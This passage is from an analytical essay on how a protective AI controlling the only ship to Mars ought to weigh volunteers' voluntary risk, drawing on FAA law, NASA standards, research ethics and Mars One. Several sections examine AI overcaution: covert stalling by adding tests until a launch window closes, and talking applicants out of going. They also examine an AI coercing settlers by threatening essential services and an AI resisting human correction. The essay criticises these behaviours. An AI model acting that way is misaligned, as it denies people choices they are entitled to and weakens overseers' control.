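How much the AI contributes to the deaths depends on whether the hundred people could leave without it. If they would go anyway, its help saves 25 lives in the opening example, and it would be strange to call that complicity. If they can't go without it, all 15 deaths depend on its help, but so does the freedom of all hundred to leave. Since its refusal would then work as a ban, the AI can't cite its decisive role in the deaths and still treat refusing as a private matter.

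English common law required innkeepers and public carriers to take any traveller who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse, such as a lack of room. An AI that controls every ship is like the only inn on the road, so this rule counts against the argument that it may refuse because nobody owes strangers a spaceship. Discomfort at having helped is a much weaker reason to refuse than a lack of room.

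The comparison has limits, because a carrier only had to run its usual route and no passenger could demand a new one. The hundred can claim a fair hearing and a reasonable share of the AI's help, but not however much help Mars might require. The AI could also publish its designs and let other people build the ship, which would make its refusal less like a ban. But if they built it less well, more of the hundred would die, and the AI would have avoided blame by leaving them in more danger.

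## Choosing a rule for voluntary risk

Once the AI has dealt with the dangers to children, rescuers and everyone else who never volunteered, the remaining danger is mostly what the hundred volunteers accept for themselves. The AI needs a rule for how much of that danger to allow. If it judged each request separately, the people it refused would ask why it had let others go, and it should be able to answer them.

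Governments, space agencies and ethicists have tried or proposed four kinds of rule. The table applies them to three imaginary ships. The 35 per cent risk of early death is the average of the three forecasts in the earlier example. The ceiling of one in six is about the highest risk that many informed people have accepted, according to the historical record.

| Rule | 3% risk, halving at each launch window | 35% risk, halving at each window | 35% risk, not expected to fall |
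|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice after disclosure | Go | Go | Go |
| Fixed ceiling of one in six | Go | Wait two windows | Refuse |
| The same ceiling with exceptions | Go | Wait two windows | Go only if the case is exceptional |
| Refusal until the danger falls | Wait | Wait | Wait, perhaps for good |

### Free choice after disclosure

American law on private spaceflight is the nearest working model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries to protect the public, but Congress has barred it from making most rules for the safety of the people on board. Congress imposed the bar in 2004, for eight years, so that a young industry could develop with fewer burdens. It has extended this "learning period" several times, most recently in December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. The Congressional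 Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) gives the current expiry date as 1 January 2028, when the bar would have lasted 23 years.

In place of safety rules, operators must warn everyone aboard in writing about the risks and tell passengers that the US government has not certified the spacecraft. Passengers must also waive claims against the federal government. Several states, including Florida and Texas, shield operators from most lawsuits by passengers who signed a warning, but not from suits over gross negligence.

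The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. It can also set requirements for the crew, such as medical checks and life support, because it counts the crew as part of the system that keeps the public safe. A pilot therefore gets more protection than a passenger. This fits Mill's harm principle, since a pilot who passes out could crash the ship on people below.

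Nobody could have written good safety rules in 2004 for spacecraft that hardly existed, and early rules might have locked in bad designs. Free choice lets operators try different designs and passengers judge what a flight is worth to them. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial spaceflight, although a test flight in 2014 killed a pilot. In April 2025 an industry committee convened by the FAA saw no urgent need for new rules.

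Operators benefit from the bar, however, and outside reviewers have been less patient. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the FAA hired to assess the industry, recommended in 2023 that Congress let the bar expire. The FAA reported the same year that it and the industry were ready to move to a new system. Operators were supposed to agree on voluntary safety standards while the bar lasted, but in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called their progress slow. The FAA estimated that year that its first full rules could take effect around April 2028 if Congress did not extend the bar again. Congress extended it that December, so the rules will probably come later.

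The American approach suits short flights much better than settlement. After a fatal tourist flight, the FAA can require changes before the next one, but the first serious failure on Mars might kill all hundred settlers. The FAA also has authority only over launch and re-entry. In the invented forecast, launch causes one of the 18 early deaths, so any rules the FAA might write after 2028 would not cover the other 17.

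Under free choice, a protective AI would also have to build the ship, whereas a government only has to stand aside. A signed warning doesn't determine how much help the signer can claim. If ten people want to leave next month in a ship with a 90 per cent chance of killing them, the AI can offer them a safer one later without treating them as children. If no safer ship is possible, the only guidance the rule gives the AI is that the ten have read the warning.

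### A fixed risk ceiling

NASA limits how much risk its astronauts may take. Its career radiation limit and its 1 in 30 risk threshold for the Artemis landings apply no matter how much a crew wants to fly. In its 2014 report for the National Academies, the Institute of Medicine committee explained that NASA bases its health standards on medical evidence and flight experience. NASA reviews these standards every five years, or sooner if new data warrant it.

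Medical researchers have long asked whether volunteers may accept any level of risk. American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. It forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps" when the researchers are also the subjects. American research regulations set no maximum risk for consenting adults, but ethics boards may approve a study only if its risks are reasonable in relation to the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained.

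The bioethicist David Resnik argued in 2012 that this leaves healthy volunteers too exposed, and proposed that none should face more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. He thought volunteers seldom fully understand the risks, and that limits also protect research institutions from the damage a death would do. Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe had argued in 2009 against any preset limit, but they urged caution about exposing people to a substantial chance of serious harm, because nobody can be sure that a given study will benefit society.

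Resnik's limit would rule out most first attempts on Everest if it applied outside medicine, since between 1 and 1.7 per cent of those climbers have died and others have lost fingers or toes. He did not intend it to apply that widely, and like the Nuremberg judges he treated people who experiment on themselves as a special case. The hundred are more like self-experimenters than patients in a trial, because the project is their own. But if the AI designs the ship and collects their medical data, it is partly the experimenter. It would be reasonable to apply a research risk limit to any extra danger that the AI's studies added.

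A fixed ceiling also protects the decision from pressure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. But it allows for clear rules where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A protector with one ship has all of these problems. If it publishes a ceiling, it can't be talked into launching a ship that is too risky, or hold back one that is safe enough because of vague unease. Volunteers also know how much safer their plan has to become.

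The ceiling applies to a forecast, and the AI has several. A ceiling of one death in four would let the hundred go under the most likely forecast of 18 deaths, but stop them under the average of 35. Anyone who wanted the ship to leave would argue for the lower figure. NASA's managers once believed the Shuttle was a thousand times safer than their engineers thought, and no ceiling would have helped if the managers had supplied the forecast. The AI should therefore compare the ceiling with an average that includes an allowance for unforeseen dangers, and let independent experts check the calculation.

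A single ceiling also treats very different losses alike. With an 18 per cent chance of early death, a 35-year-old with 50 years left would lose nine years on average, while a 70-year-old with 15 years left would lose only 2.7. A higher ceiling for older volunteers would reflect that difference, though some people would take it to mean that older lives matter less. NASA avoids this problem with radiation by using the same limit at every age. The committee wanted NASA to accept some differences in risk between groups so that more people had a fair chance to fly.

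### A ceiling with exceptions

A Mars mission would probably break NASA's health standards. The National Academies committee had to recommend whether NASA should loosen the standards, write a separate and more permissive set for long exploration missions, or keep the standards and grant exceptions. The committee thought loosening them to permit a mission would be arbitrary, because NASA already revises its standards when the evidence changes. It rejected a separate set because it saw no compelling reason to accept more risk in exploration than in other spaceflight, and because it thought there was too little evidence to set numerical limits. It therefore recommended exceptions, which NASA would decide at three levels.

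At the first level, NASA decides whether any mission may break the standards, and on what conditions. If none may, missions that would break them wait for better protection or better knowledge. NASA should settle the conditions before it considers a particular mission, so that nobody can tailor them to one they already favour. At the second level, NASA uses an independent ethical review to help judge whether a specific mission meets the conditions, and decides how far that mission may exceed each standard. At the third level, NASA picks a crew and each astronaut decides whether to go.

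The committee left it to NASA to decide whether to grant any exception. AFP's *Health risks of Mars mission would exceed NASA limits* (2014) quotes the committee's warning that exceptions "should be rare and occur only in extenuating circumstances". The committee also suggested eight criteria, some of which fit the hundred better than others.

| What the mission must have or show | Does this fit the hundred? |
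|---|---|
| Exceptionally great social value | Only for help they want from the public |
| Great urgency | Only as urgency for the volunteer |
| Benefits that many people share | Poorly |
| A better case than other ways of meeting its aims | Yes, though robots can't live there for them |
| Proof that it can't meet existing standards | Yes |
| A commitment to minimise harm and keep learning | Yes |
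| Rigorous consent | Yes |
| Health care and monitoring for life | Yes, but the clinic has to be on Mars |

It is fair to make a state show exceptional value, urgency and shared benefits before it sends its employees, because it is spending money that taxpayers had to pay, and astronauts who turn down a flight may fear for their careers. The hundred are asking on their own behalf. Nobody makes a climber prove that a climb will benefit the public or can't wait until next year. If the AI demanded such proof from the hundred, it would almost never let them go, because robots can do most of the science and a refuge that takes a century to finish doesn't depend on the next ship.

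The AI could keep the purpose of those three criteria and change what they measure. The hundred would have to show social value only if they wanted something from others, such as a subsidy. The AI would judge urgency separately for each volunteer. In the earlier waiting example, a 70-year-old loses expected years on Mars by waiting even one window, while a 35-year-old gains by waiting for two, so the older volunteer has the better claim to an exception. And since a private venture need not benefit everyone, the AI would check instead that it doesn't impose serious burdens on people who never agreed to it.

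Mars volunteers, like astronauts, are unusually ready to accept danger. That is a reason to set a ceiling on the danger they can accept, but not to keep a stricter public test that requires their journey to benefit everyone else.

Exceptions also suit single missions better than a settlement, which needs ship after ship. Nearly every crew bound for Mars would eventually exceed NASA's radiation limit, so nearly every ship would need an exception. An AI that granted them all would in effect be applying a separate standard, and it might do better to adopt one openly. The committee had been asked about astronauts, and it found no reason to let NASA expose some of them to more danger than others. The AI has a reason to allow private settlers more danger, because they have chosen the place as their home and nobody is sending them. They could have a higher ceiling than a state sets for its employees,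 with exceptions only for unusual cases, such as a 70-year-old who wants a seat on a ship that slightly exceeds it.

### Refusal until the danger falls

In *Elon Musk, Mars, and bioethics*, written in 2023 after an uncrewed Starship crashed, the philosopher Konrad Szocik doubts that civilian ethics can currently justify a crewed Mars mission. He points out that military ethics, unlike civilian ethics, sometimes puts the group's interests above a soldier's health or life. The organisers of a civilian mission therefore can't appeal to a higher good, and may find it hard to justify exposing a crew to serious risks of death, accident and disease.

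Szocik suggests postponing the mission until technology and medicine have removed most of the danger, or changing the astronauts, perhaps by editing genes that affect their resistance to that danger. Gene editing would have its own risks, and a volunteer could reasonably prefer a few per cent chance of a fatal cancer to an untested change in their body.

His argument is strongest against a government that sends people for national prestige, and he suspects that the real goals of a Mars mission will be political and military. It is much weaker against the hundred, because they are not sacrificing their welfare for anyone else. Adults in civilian life may already climb Everest for purely personal reasons. His objection would apply again if a sponsor encouraged the hundred to die early for a refuge that only later generations would use.

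A protective AI has a better reason to delay a venture when the danger is falling fast, because most young volunteers would then get more years on Mars by waiting. But a rule of refusing until the danger falls is incomplete unless the AI states how far it has to fall, which would make the rule a ceiling on risk. Without that number, the delay can turn into a ban that the AI never has to defend, since there will always be one more improvement to wait for.

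Tying the rule to the pace of improvement doesn't solve this. If an AI refused permission whenever waiting for the next launch window would halve the risk, it would hold back a ship with a 1 per cent chance of killing its crew, but approve one with a 60 per cent chance if nobody knew how to improve it. When a ship is already under the risk ceiling, delay works better as advice. The AI can show each person on board what they would gain by waiting, and then let them choose. When a ship is over the ceiling, the AI should name the tests or repairs that would bring it under.

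### What AI companies tell their models

Companies have written rules for AI assistants whose users want to do dangerous things, but nobody has written them for an AI that controls the only ship to Mars. One example is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Askell and colleagues published on 21 January 2026. If a user wants to take up "a legal but very dangerous activity" or a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision belongs to the user.

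The constitution also lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, whether the person consented, how vulnerable they are, and how much difference Claude's help makes. These considerations conflict for a one-way mission, since the volunteers consent but the harm is grave and permanent. Askell and colleagues add that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

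OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version organises its guidance around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already included users among the people whom the company's models should not seriously harm.

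Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on paternalism from the new version. Under it, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should instead point out consequences the user may have missed and help them think. It should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

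Both companies therefore favour warning people and then respecting their choice, which is close to soft paternalism. But the example in the quoted passage is an angry email that the user might regret sending, and people can apologise for an email. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and a one-way trip to Mars would be a very difficult case.

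An assistant that followed either document would probably tell the hundred the odds, voice its concerns and help them plan. A protector can't simply copy that behaviour, because when it has the only ship, its answer settles whether the hundred go. By contrast, a climber who discusses a winter climb with an assistant can ignore it or ask someone else, and still has to find a partner and walk up the mountain.

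Anthropic's example also concerns a legal activity. Legislators have already decided that people may climb mountains but may not fight duels, and an assistant can work within those limits. The protector's own decision, however, would determine what the hundred are free to do, so it can't use existing permission as evidence that the danger is acceptable.

The protective AI's mistakes would also reach everyone at once. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its answer works as a policy for all of them. If 1,000 people ask an assistant about a climb with a 1 per cent risk of death and 50 go, the expected toll is half a death, and many of the climbers will have checked the advice against a guidebook. If 1,000 people board the protective AI's ships at an 18 per cent risk of early death, about 180 will die early. If the AI's estimate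 is only half the true risk, about 360 will, and the passengers will have had no second forecast to check.

### Who should decide

The AI would have advantages as the judge. It would estimate the odds more accurately than anyone, it would have no career that depended on the launch date, and it could treat similar cases alike. But a forecast of deaths doesn't determine how much danger is worth accepting for a life on Mars, and two well-informed people can disagree about that without either being wrong.

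If the AI decided alone, people might also be unable to correct it. Askell and colleagues accept that training is still imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views. They want Claude not to undermine legitimate human checks on it, even when it is confident it is right. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models should similarly support oversight and correction under the new Model Spec, and flag their disagreements. An AI with the final say over who may leave Earth would fit badly with either approach.

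A human institution could hear appeals and answer to the public, but it would have weaknesses too. The FAA must by law both promote and regulate commercial spaceflight. NASA has to fly missions and also judge whether they are safe enough, which the National Academies committee saw as a possible conflict of interest. The committee wanted NASA to include former astronauts among its independent advisers, explain its decisions in public and invite comments. Even an independent institution might refuse too often, because the public will blame it for a ship that explodes and may never hear about people who spent their lives wishing they had gone.

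Volunteers know best what the venture is worth to them. But they can't decide how much danger their children or rescuers should bear, and agreeing to the risk doesn't entitle them to unlimited help.

These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the decision. A human authority should publicly set the risk ceiling and the protections for other people before anyone applies. The AI should estimate the risk, help reduce it, check each venture against the rules and advise the volunteers. Below the ceiling, volunteers whose consent is sound should make the final decision on whether to go, and neither the authority nor the AI should overrule them merely because it would have chosen differently. A human panel should hear requests for exceptions, with the AI's forecast available to it.

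The AI may think the body has set the risk limit too high, for example at one in three when the AI would prefer one in ten. Askell and colleagues let Claude decline a task openly, but not do deliberately poor work while implying that it is doing its best. The protective AI has less room to decline, because with only one ship its refusal would overturn the body's decision. It should publish its objection and then build the safest ship it can. If it keeps adding tests until the launch window closes, it is secretly enforcing its own limit.

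## Setting conditions and keeping watch

Suppose the hundred have passed every consent check, and the AI expects 5 per cent of them to die early if robots first test the landers and prepare a base. That is under the ceiling, so the hundred may go. But if they all left in the same launch window, all their lives would depend on a forecast that no crew had tested. The AI could instead permit them to go in stages, each depending on how the last one went.

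### What a permission should contain

| Condition | Risk it lowers | What it takes from the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed landings first | Faulty landers | At least one launch window |
| Supplies and shelter already in place | Hunger, suffocation and radiation in the first months | The chance to build the first shelter by hand |
| A small first crew | Many deaths from one unforeseen danger | Two years or more for everyone who waits |
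| A return vehicle, where possible | Slow illness, and being trapped by regret | Cargo space, and some of the finality |
| Independent review | Wishful forecasts | Time, and some control |
| Shared data on every failure | The same accident happening twice | Trade secrets and some privacy |

The American Moon programme became more gradual in 2026. Artemis III had been planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972, the first crewed flight of SpaceX's lander and the first use of new spacesuits. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, called this a "stacking of firsts" and rated the mission high risk, according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. Two days after the panel's report, NASA announced that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit and that a later flight would make the landing. NASA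 (2026) plans to send four astronauts on the revised mission in 2027. The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it had already been changing course, so the panel may not have prompted the decision.

A Mars permission could borrow the principle by forbidding any crew from being the first to use a lander, an air plant or a return rocket. SpaceX's 2025 plan partly followed this principle. Aerospace America reports that about 20 more ships, most carrying robots, were to follow the first five. But the permission has to specify what the test ships must do. SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA's original contract with SpaceX required only a "skeleton" lander for the test, which didn't need to lift off from the Moon. NASA later added a lift-off, but it still doesn't require either of its lander companies to rehearse the whole trip from the surface to docking before astronauts depend on it.

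The AI can use the launch windows to work out how much to store on Mars. A relief ship could take about 32 months to arrive, and if it crashed, the next would arrive 26 months later. The AI should therefore land nearly five years of food, oxygen and spare parts before anyone leaves Earth.

A first crew of 20 limits the number of deaths if the forecast is badly wrong. At the 63 per cent death rate in the worst of the earlier forecasts, about 13 people would die, compared with 63 in a crew of 100. A much smaller crew would risk fewer lives but might have only one doctor, which would make the venture more dangerous for each person.

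A return vehicle on Mars wouldn't help much in a sudden emergency, because it could leave only when Earth and Mars were in the right positions. It would help a settler whose bones were weakening, or who badly wanted to go home. Robots would have to fuel one on Mars and fly it back empty before anyone relied on it. Any volunteers who feel that a way back spoils the commitment wouldn't have to use it.

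The safety panel is a good model for independent review because it reports to Congress as well as to NASA, so the agency can't easily suppress its advice. But the panel can't stop a launch. In October 2026 it was still pressing for changes, according to SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026). The human authority that sets the ceiling should have to answer its reviewers in public before each departure, and the reviewers should have a deadline.

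Companies will resist sharing data. When NASA published its investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule in February 2026, it blacked out many details to protect Boeing's proprietary information. The Space Review's *We failed them* notes that the heaviest redactions cover the technical causes of the capsule's leaks and thruster failures, the details another spacecraft builder would most want to know. A protector that supplies the ships can make disclosure a condition of its help. Settlers' medical records need more care, because even an anonymous record may identify someone in a crew of 20.

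### A stopping rule

A stopping rule is a condition fixed in advance that halts further departures, such as a number of deaths. Suppose each of the first 20 settlers has a 5 per cent chance of dying by the end of the first year on Mars. The AI should expect one death. If the deaths are independent, meaning that one settler's death doesn't change the chances of the others, the probability of exactly k deaths is

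C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 20. The table compares this with what would happen if the true risk were 20 per cent.

| Deaths among 20 | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 58.9% |

Four deaths would be strong evidence against the forecast, because a venture with a true risk of 5 per cent would lose four or more people only about 1.6 per cent of the time. But a rule that requires four deaths would miss a risk of 20 per cent about two times in five. The other 80 volunteers would then leave, and on average 16 of them would die instead of the forecast four.

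Stopping at three deaths would catch the higher risk 79 per cent of the time, but it would also halt a venture whose risk was forecast correctly 7.5 per cent of the time. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in five chance that the true risk is 20 per cent, and that a halt would let it bring the risk back down to 5 per cent. On average, stopping at three deaths instead of four then saves about half a life and adds about 15 years of waiting, shared among 80 people, so three looks like the better threshold here.

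The first crew would finish its first year about 18 months after launch, eight months before the next launch window opens, so the AI would have the full count before anyone else launched.

The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that deaths are independent. If all 20 settlers travel in one ship with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, the expected number of deaths is still one, but either nobody dies or all 20 do. The chance of four or more deaths is then 5 per cent, or almost 10 per cent if they travel in two ships of ten. A crash counts as one failure however many people it kills. The *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters killed seven people each but count as two failed flights, not 14.

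Survival is also weaker evidence of safety when one accident could kill everyone. If the true risk of death were 20 per cent, twenty settlers facing independent dangers would all survive only about 1 per cent of the time, so a record without deaths would be strong evidence that the risk was lower. Twenty people sharing that risk in one ship would all survive 80 per cent of the time, so their safe arrival would be little more evidence of safety than a single successful test flight.

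The AI should therefore count accidents as well as deaths. It could halt departures after three separate deaths, after any accident that destroys a ship or a section of the base, or after any near miss that leaves the crew with no working backup. A halt would apply only to new settlers, and supply ships would keep flying. Departures would resume once investigators had found the cause, engineers had fixed it, and the human authority had approved a new forecast.

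### How repeated warnings come to seem normal

NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch the Shuttle, and followed it before the *Challenger* disaster. When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she expected to find that managers had broken the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how she changed her mind after reading records in the National Archives.

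Engineers could inspect the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters only after a flight. When seals came back eroded, they tried a fix such as a heat-resistant putty, and they accepted the remaining risk because the Shuttle kept returning safely. In Vaughan's account, reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original design. The limit on acceptable damage rose a little each time, and nobody noticed how much it had risen overall. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

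Before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They didn't have enough data to convince NASA's managers. Their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C). According to AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US government patient safety site, Vaughan also blamed knowledge that stayed inside separate groups and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results.

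More honest managers might have made the same mistake, and so might an honest AI. An AI is right to lower its estimate of the overall risk of landing after each safe landing, but if the same valve leaked on six of those landings, it has also had six warnings about the valve. It should keep a record of each part's original limit, treat every reading outside that limit as a failure even if nobody was hurt, and show reviewers the total change since the first flight.

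The pattern continued after the Shuttle with Boeing's Starliner capsule. Its thrusters had failed on uncrewed flights in 2019 and 2022, and NASA accepted the risk without solving the underlying heat problem. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as two astronauts approached the space station, and the capsule could not move forward until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. According to The Space Review, some people in the later arguments felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill".

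Slipping launch dates made this worse. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch. In the end NASA brought the capsule back empty, and its caution was justified, because another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for a control that a crew would have needed to survive.

A protective AI should put the burden of proving safety on the people who want to launch. It should also announce a launch date only after the ship has passed its tests. Ships can leave for Mars only during certain launch windows, so the AI has to be willing to miss one if the ship isn't ready.

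### When the AI may intervene after departure

Once settlers are on Mars, the easiest case is a settler who asks for help. The AI should help, even if the settler signed a waiver of rescue years earlier. But it may have to weigh the request against other people's needs, for example if one homesick settler wants to take the only return ship.

In an emergency there may be no time to ask. If a wall cracks while everyone is asleep, the AI should seal the section first and wake them afterwards. The reasoning is the same as in Mill's bridge example, since hardly anyone wants to suffocate. A settler who would rather die than have a certain treatment can record that in advance, and the AI should respect the record if the settler was thinking clearly when making it and it clearly applies to the situation. After any emergency, the AI should explain what it did and hand back control.

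Acting against a settler's wishes is the hardest kind of intervention to justify. Suppose a geologist wants to drive alone across unmapped ground, with a 2 per cent chance of dying. The AI can warn her and offer a robot companion, but if she is competent and nobody else depends on the trip, it shouldn't lock the rover. It may stop her if she's taking the base's only spare air pump. If she suddenly wants to walk outside without a suit, it may hold the door closed while a doctor finds out what is wrong.

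The AI also must not get its way by threatening to withdraw services. If it runs the air plant, it could use that threat to win every argument, so settlers need to be able to run essential machines without it. NASA requires its crewed ships to allow manual control in every phase of flight. SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the Starship lander meets this requirement, and that NASA's own tracking shows the problem getting worse. With manual control, a frightened person may override a correct automated decision. But it's still worth having on a planet nobody can leave quickly, since the settlers couldn't otherwise correct an AI that had gone wrong.

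### Whether a promise of rescue makes people reckless

Some people drive faster in safer cars. Psychologists call this risk compensation, and it could undo part of the benefit of a rescue system. The evidence from the wilderness is mixed. *The Influence of Hand-Held Information and Communication Technology on Visitor Perceptions* (Martin and Pope, 2012) reports a survey of 235 overnight visitors to a remote stretch of the Californian coast. Forty per cent called themselves risk-takers, and they were significantly more likely than the rest to say they would take chances if they carried devices such as rescue beacons.

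Martin and Pope also describe four hikers who called for help with a beacon and said they would never have tried the route without it. But survey answers are self-reported, and one group of hikers is only an anecdote. The closest thing to an experiment in their review is Holden's comparison of student groups on Outward Bound trips. Students who knew their leader had a satellite phone felt no safer, and no more comfortable taking risks, than students who didn't know. But the trips were supervised, so the students had little freedom to be reckless.

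Avalanche transceivers, which help rescuers find buried skiers, cut the death rate among ski tourers in open mountains but not among people skiing off-piste near resorts. Researchers suspected that the off-piste skiers with transceivers chose more dangerous slopes. That is plausible, but those skiers might have chosen such slopes anyway and bought transceivers because of the danger.

A rescue guarantee probably makes some people bolder, by an amount nobody has measured well. It would increase deaths overall only if it made them much bolder. If rescue saves half of the people who get into trouble, settlers would have to get into trouble twice as often for deaths to return to their old level. Leaving people to die so that others will be careful would be cruel and, on this evidence, unnecessary. It is more sensible to provide rescue and describe it accurately. Settlers should practise emergencies,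 see how long a robot takes to reach them, and know which accidents it couldn't reach in time.

### Signs of too much protection

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, four months after "Little Lost Robot". Its robots, the humanoids, exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small town offering a free trial. When Underhill, a salesman of cruder robots, runs a stop light, a humanoid politely tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Another asks him to sign over his business, which it calls a legal formality. When he objects, it tells him he has no choice.

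Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the result as a world where anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. People who still resist get brain surgery, which, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, removes the impulse to rebel and the memory of rebelling.

Counting refusals isn't enough. In the story, the humanoids' patients no longer ask for anything after the operation, so the humanoids have nobody left to refuse. Nobody expects a real protector to offer the hundred an operation, but it could talk people out of going to Mars one by one and still report that it had approved every application. The number of people who enquire, apply and drop out therefore matters too, especially if many drop out soon after speaking to the AI.

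It is a bad sign if the AI refuses more ventures while the forecast risk is steady or falling, though the refusals may be proper if a new danger has come to light. Adding a test after a valve cracks is ordinary engineering, but the AI should explain any test it adds only after a ship has passed all the others. An auditor could ask the AI which result would lead it to approve the ship, and if it can't name one, the test is probably a way of refusing.

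### Signs of too little

A protector that is too permissive will tend to record suspiciously few serious incidents. NASA placed the 2024 Starliner flight in its top mishap category only in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that this category covers an unexpected loss of control as well as the loss of a spacecraft, so the flight qualified although nobody was hurt. The delay did harm during the mission itself. SpaceQ reports that the safety panel found staff were unsure who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk. The panel wants NASA's rules to require a prompt declaration after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

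If a growing settlement reports fewer near misses every year, it may be getting safer, or its people may have stopped reporting them. The AI can compare the reports with the machines' logs. If the logs show twelve pressure drops and the settlers reported three, the reports are unreliable.

The other sign is a gap between what recruits and planners know. The AI could ask each group separately how likely the crew is to die and what would probably kill them. If the planners say one in ten and the recruits say one in fifty, departures should wait until the recruits have heard what the planners know. The passengers on *Titan* could easily have underestimated their risk in this way.

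### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

A refused volunteer should get written reasons that state the rule, the forecast and the change that would reverse the decision. "The landing risk is 9 per cent and the limit is 5" gives engineers something to fix, whereas "too dangerous" does not. The AI should also publish its reasons for approvals so that relatives and critics can challenge them. It can leave out names and medical details.

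Appeals should go to a human panel that can hire its own experts, because otherwise the AI would supply all the evidence about whether it made a mistake. The panel also needs to hear from people who think a permission is too generous, including engineers who fear for their jobs. It must decide well before the launch window, since a volunteer who wins an appeal after the ship leaves has still lost two years. If the panel overturns nothing over many cases, outsiders should review a sample to find out whether the AI's decisions were remarkably good or the panel was approving them without proper scrutiny.

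A permission should expire after one launch window, so that nobody boards relying on a forecast that later accidents have made outdated. A refusal should expire then too, unless the AI defends it again with current evidence. Expiry dates can fail if renewal is too easy. Congress originally set the American ban on safety rules for space passengers to last eight years, but has since extended it to 23. To prevent that, the authority could require a new public case for each renewal and let the decision expire if nobody makes one. An expired refusal would let the volunteers go if their ship was under the ceiling, but an expired permission would keep the next ship on the ground.

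## Working through two cases: a one-way Mars settlement and a deep-sea habitat

Mars One's published plan comes closest to offering what the hundred want, a one-way trip to Mars for ordinary volunteers. Nobody has advertised permanent life on the sea floor, but people have lived there for days or weeks at a time since the 1960s. A protective AI can apply the same steps to both ventures. Neither has a reliable death rate, so some of the numbers below are assumptions, marked as such, and the rest come from sources.

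### What Mars One offered

The Dutch entrepreneur Bas Lansdorp announced Mars One in 2012. *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission* (Do, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reconstructed the mission's design, mostly from the company's website. A test lander and a communications satellite would launch in 2018, followed by a rover in 2020 and six capsules carrying living quarters, life support and supplies in 2022. The rover would link the capsules into a base, where machines would bake water out of the soil and fill the tanks with air. Four people would leave Earth in 2024 and grow all their own food. Four more would follow every 26 months.

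Mars One (2017) argued that leaving out the return flight would cut the cost by 90 per cent. The company expected to land the first crew for $6 billion, raised largely by selling broadcasting rights.

In September 2013 Mars One claimed more than 200,000 applicants, but SpaceNews notes that this counted everyone who had started the process. IBTimes UK reported that the company's chief medical officer later gave figures of 202,586 registrations and 4,227 completed applications, so about 2 per cent of those who registered finished the form and paid the fee. Joseph Roche, an Irish academic who reached the last hundred candidates, put the number at 2,761, according to TheJournal.ie. Both lower figures come from people involved in the selection, so neither is independent, but either number of applicants would have filled the first ship hundreds of times over.

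### A simulated death on day 68

Do and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer model of the base that covered the 26 months between the first crew's arrival and the second's. The simulated crew was two men and two women, all aged 35, who slept, exercised and worked on a schedule based on the International Space Station's. The model tracked food, water and air, and stopped if any passed a limit that would endanger the crew. Where Mars One had published no figure, the team used NASA handbooks or data from station equipment.

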